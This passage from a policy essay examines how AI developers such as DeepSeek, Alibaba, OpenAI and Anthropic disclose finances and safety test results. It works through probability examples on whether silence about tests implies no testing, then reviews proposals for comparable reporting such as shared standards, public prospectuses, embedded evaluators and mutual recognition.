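Z.ai and MiniMax do little besides AI, so their reported spending and losses come mostly from AI. Alibaba's annual reports also disclose spending and legal risks, but they cover online shopping and cloud computing as well as Qwen, which makes it harder to tell what Alibaba spends on its models. SpaceX's prospectus also covers other businesses, so xAI's spending is harder to identify.

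Anthropic discloses far more about its finances than DeepSeek does, but Z.ai discloses more than OpenAI. Much of the apparent national difference in financial disclosure is therefore a difference in ownership. The gap may shrink even if attitudes in China don't change, since DeepSeek and Moonshot could both go public in 2027.

Whether a company is publicly listed explains much less about its safety disclosure. Anthropic published system cards before it listed, and OpenAI publishes safety results as a private company. Meta has been listed for years and publishes little about its models' dangers. In the 2025 transparency index, the five companies listed at the time (IBM, Google, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba) averaged 46.4 and the eight private ones averaged 37.1, but without IBM the listed average falls to 34.3 (calculated from the index scores). Investors want to know about costs, contracts and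 lawsuits, which a company can disclose without publishing safety test results.

### The argument from silence

Critics often treat missing results as evidence that a firm ran no tests. Written out, the argument goes:

1. A firm that tests its models for serious dangers has good reason to publish the results.
2. This firm has published none.
3. So it probably didn't test.

Transformer came close to this argument in an article on DeepSeek V3.2. The article first called the company irresponsible only if it had skipped its tests, but by the end it referred to DeepSeek's "apparent negligence" without that condition.

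How much a firm's silence shows about whether it tests its models depends on how often firms that test publish their results. Suppose 60 of 100 firms test their models. The other 40 have no results to publish, so all of them are silent. If nine in ten of the testing firms are also silent, that adds 54, for a total of 94 silent firms. The chance that a randomly chosen silent firm has tested is then 54 in 94, or 57%, only slightly below the 60% for all firms. If only one in ten testing firms is silent, six of the 46 silent firms have tested, and the chance falls to 13%.

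For any share *q* of testing firms that stay silent, the formula is

P(tested, given silence) = 0.6*q* / (0.6*q* + 0.4)

| Testing firms that stay silent | Chance that a silent firm tested |
|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 57% |
| 2 in 3 | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 43% |
| 1 in 4 | 27% |
| 1 in 10 | 13% |

The starting figure of 60% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. Someone who starts out 90% sure that a firm tested, and thinks that only one in ten testing firms would stay silent, should still see a 47% chance that the firm tested after hearing nothing.

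SemiAnalysis found published results for 3.6% of Chinese releases, but that figure alone doesn't show how often developers tested a model and withheld the results. They could have tested 60% of the models and withheld almost all the results, or tested 3.6% and published everything. If they tested 60%, about 94% of the tested models had no published result, and a release without one still had a 59% chance of having been tested. When almost no one publishes results, a missing result is therefore weak evidence that a developer didn't test.

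Repeated silence is also weaker evidence that a firm does not test its models than it may seem. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a firm tests, and that a firm that tests has an even chance of publishing the results. If it decided separately for each model whether to publish, silence on five models would lower the chance that it tests to about 4%. If it decided once for all its models, the chance would fall only to 43%, however many models it released. Companies tend to have policies on such things, so 43% is probably closer to the truth.

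### Why a firm that tests might not publish

Some evidence suggests that companies keep quiet about things they could easily disclose. Wan and colleagues report that when the index researchers asked developers to write reports about themselves in 2024, the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. They presumably had most of this information already. Some of them disclosed that they didn't do something, and several said they used no human labour to create training data. So a company that had said nothing about a practice may or may not have been following it. These companies had agreed to take part, and those that refuse may have more to hide.

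If OpenAI or Anthropic released a flagship model without any safety results, readers would have good reason to suspect that something had gone wrong. Both companies regularly publish these results, which OpenAI has committed to in its risk policy and California law requires for the largest models. Silence from American firms in general is weaker evidence. Wan and colleagues found five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, in the exact middle of their transparency ranking, and suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one.

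Legal risk can discourage firms in the United States from publishing test results. Eadicicco and Duffy report that OpenAI faces lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT played a role in shootings and suicides. A test result showing that a company knew about a weakness could help the people suing it. This gives a firm a reason to keep results vague, or to publish them only after it has fixed the problem.

In China, a company's silence about tests of what its chatbot says means almost nothing. A company with a public chatbot has very likely run some safety tests for its government filing, but it doesn't have to publish the scores, and publishing a poor score on political content could get it into trouble. There is less reason to assume that a silent company has tested for biological risks or loss of control, because the chatbot standard doesn't call for those tests.

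DeepSeek also has reason to fear how others will use its results. Critics repeated the high jailbreak rate it reported for its own model. But good results might help reassure the governments that have banned its app from official devices. DeepSeek therefore has strong reasons to publish good results and withhold bad ones.

Silence may therefore be stronger evidence about a firm's results than about whether it tested. Take the same 100 firms, and suppose that half of the 60 that test get good results and half get bad ones. Half of those with good results publish them, but only one in ten of those with bad results does. The silent firms are then 15 with good results, 27 with bad results and 40 that never tested. Just over half of the silent firms tested, but only 18% tested and got good results, compared with 30% of all 100 firms. Silence should therefore worry a customer who wants to know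 whether a model passed its tests more than one who only wants to know whether the tests took place.

DeepSeek's silence will be more informative in future than it was over V3.2, when it broke no specific promise. If the next model card leaves out the risks DeepSeek evaluated, the company will apparently have broken a specific promise in its December 2026 policy.

### Tests that outsiders can't see

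A common reply is that silence matters even if the tests exist. A hospital that wants to run Qwen on its own computers gets little more from a secret test than from no test, because it doesn't know what Alibaba looked for or found.

This is a good reason to refuse to use a model or to give its developer a low mark for transparency, but not to accuse the developer of negligence, because a firm can test carefully and publish nothing. If the model is open-weight, the hospital can also use outside tests such as CAISI's, though someone has to pay for them each time a developer publishes none of its own.

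Transformer argues that the harm from DeepSeek's silence goes beyond users. It says the silence makes people doubt that China takes AI safety seriously, which strengthens the case for tighter limits on chip exports and gives American companies an excuse to cut corners. These effects depend on what people in Washington believe, so they could occur even if DeepSeek had tested V3.2 thoroughly.

### Proposals for comparable reporting

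The simplest proposal is a shared standard for reporting tests. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and the US research organisations Transluce and RAND, launched in late 2025 to set one. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers how independent evaluators are, how much access they get and how openly they report, according to Transformer. To make Chinese and American results comparable, a report would need to give at least the exact model version, who ran the test, whether the filters were on and how many attempts the testers made.

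A standard written by American organisations may not be readily accepted in China, and a form is of little use if companies don't fill it in. Governments could require them to answer. Wan and colleagues report that the first transparency index influenced both the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress, so a voluntary template can shape legislation.

Chakravorti proposes a second prospectus, addressed to the public (*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, 2026). He argues that the original prospectus for investors came out of railway manias, and that Anthropic's filing has little on the risks to everyone else. A public prospectus could also cover private companies, which would remove the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. But lawyers might fill it with warnings general enough to apply to any developer. An investor's prospectus is useful mainly because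 it contains audited accounts, so a public one would need something equally checkable, such as test results confirmed by an outside laboratory.

Developers could also let outside evaluators work inside the company, where they could see tests that never reach a system card. Anthropic has said it will do this unilaterally, though thezvi notes that it wants the whole industry to join before it slows development. The evaluators' contracts would determine whether the public learned anything. A Chinese company might also hesitate to give foreigners such access.

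Under mutual recognition, each government would accept tests by bodies that the other had approved. A developer could then test once and use the result in both countries. The British and American institutes already work together, as they did on Kimi K3. The obvious Chinese partner is CnAISDA, whose leaders want common international standards, according to Singer and colleagues. But as of June 2025 it was not set up to test models itself. It is a network of existing institutions, and its main job is to represent China abroad. A body such as Shanghai AI Laboratory would have to do the testing, and American officials would have to trust a Chinese institution's tests of a Chinese model.

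Governments could instead exchange results privately. Transformer calls for international agreements on AI safety and quotes the British peer Lord Clement-Jones, who wants countries to move to "joint enforceable action". An exchange could include details too dangerous to publish, such as which prompts got a model to help with a pathogen. Singer and colleagues see hawkish attitudes in both countries as an obstacle, along with the Trump administration's preference for talking about AI's opportunities. Each side might also fear that its results would help the other build better weapons. A company deciding whether to run DeepSeek's weights would still have no results to read unless the governments agreed to publish a summary.
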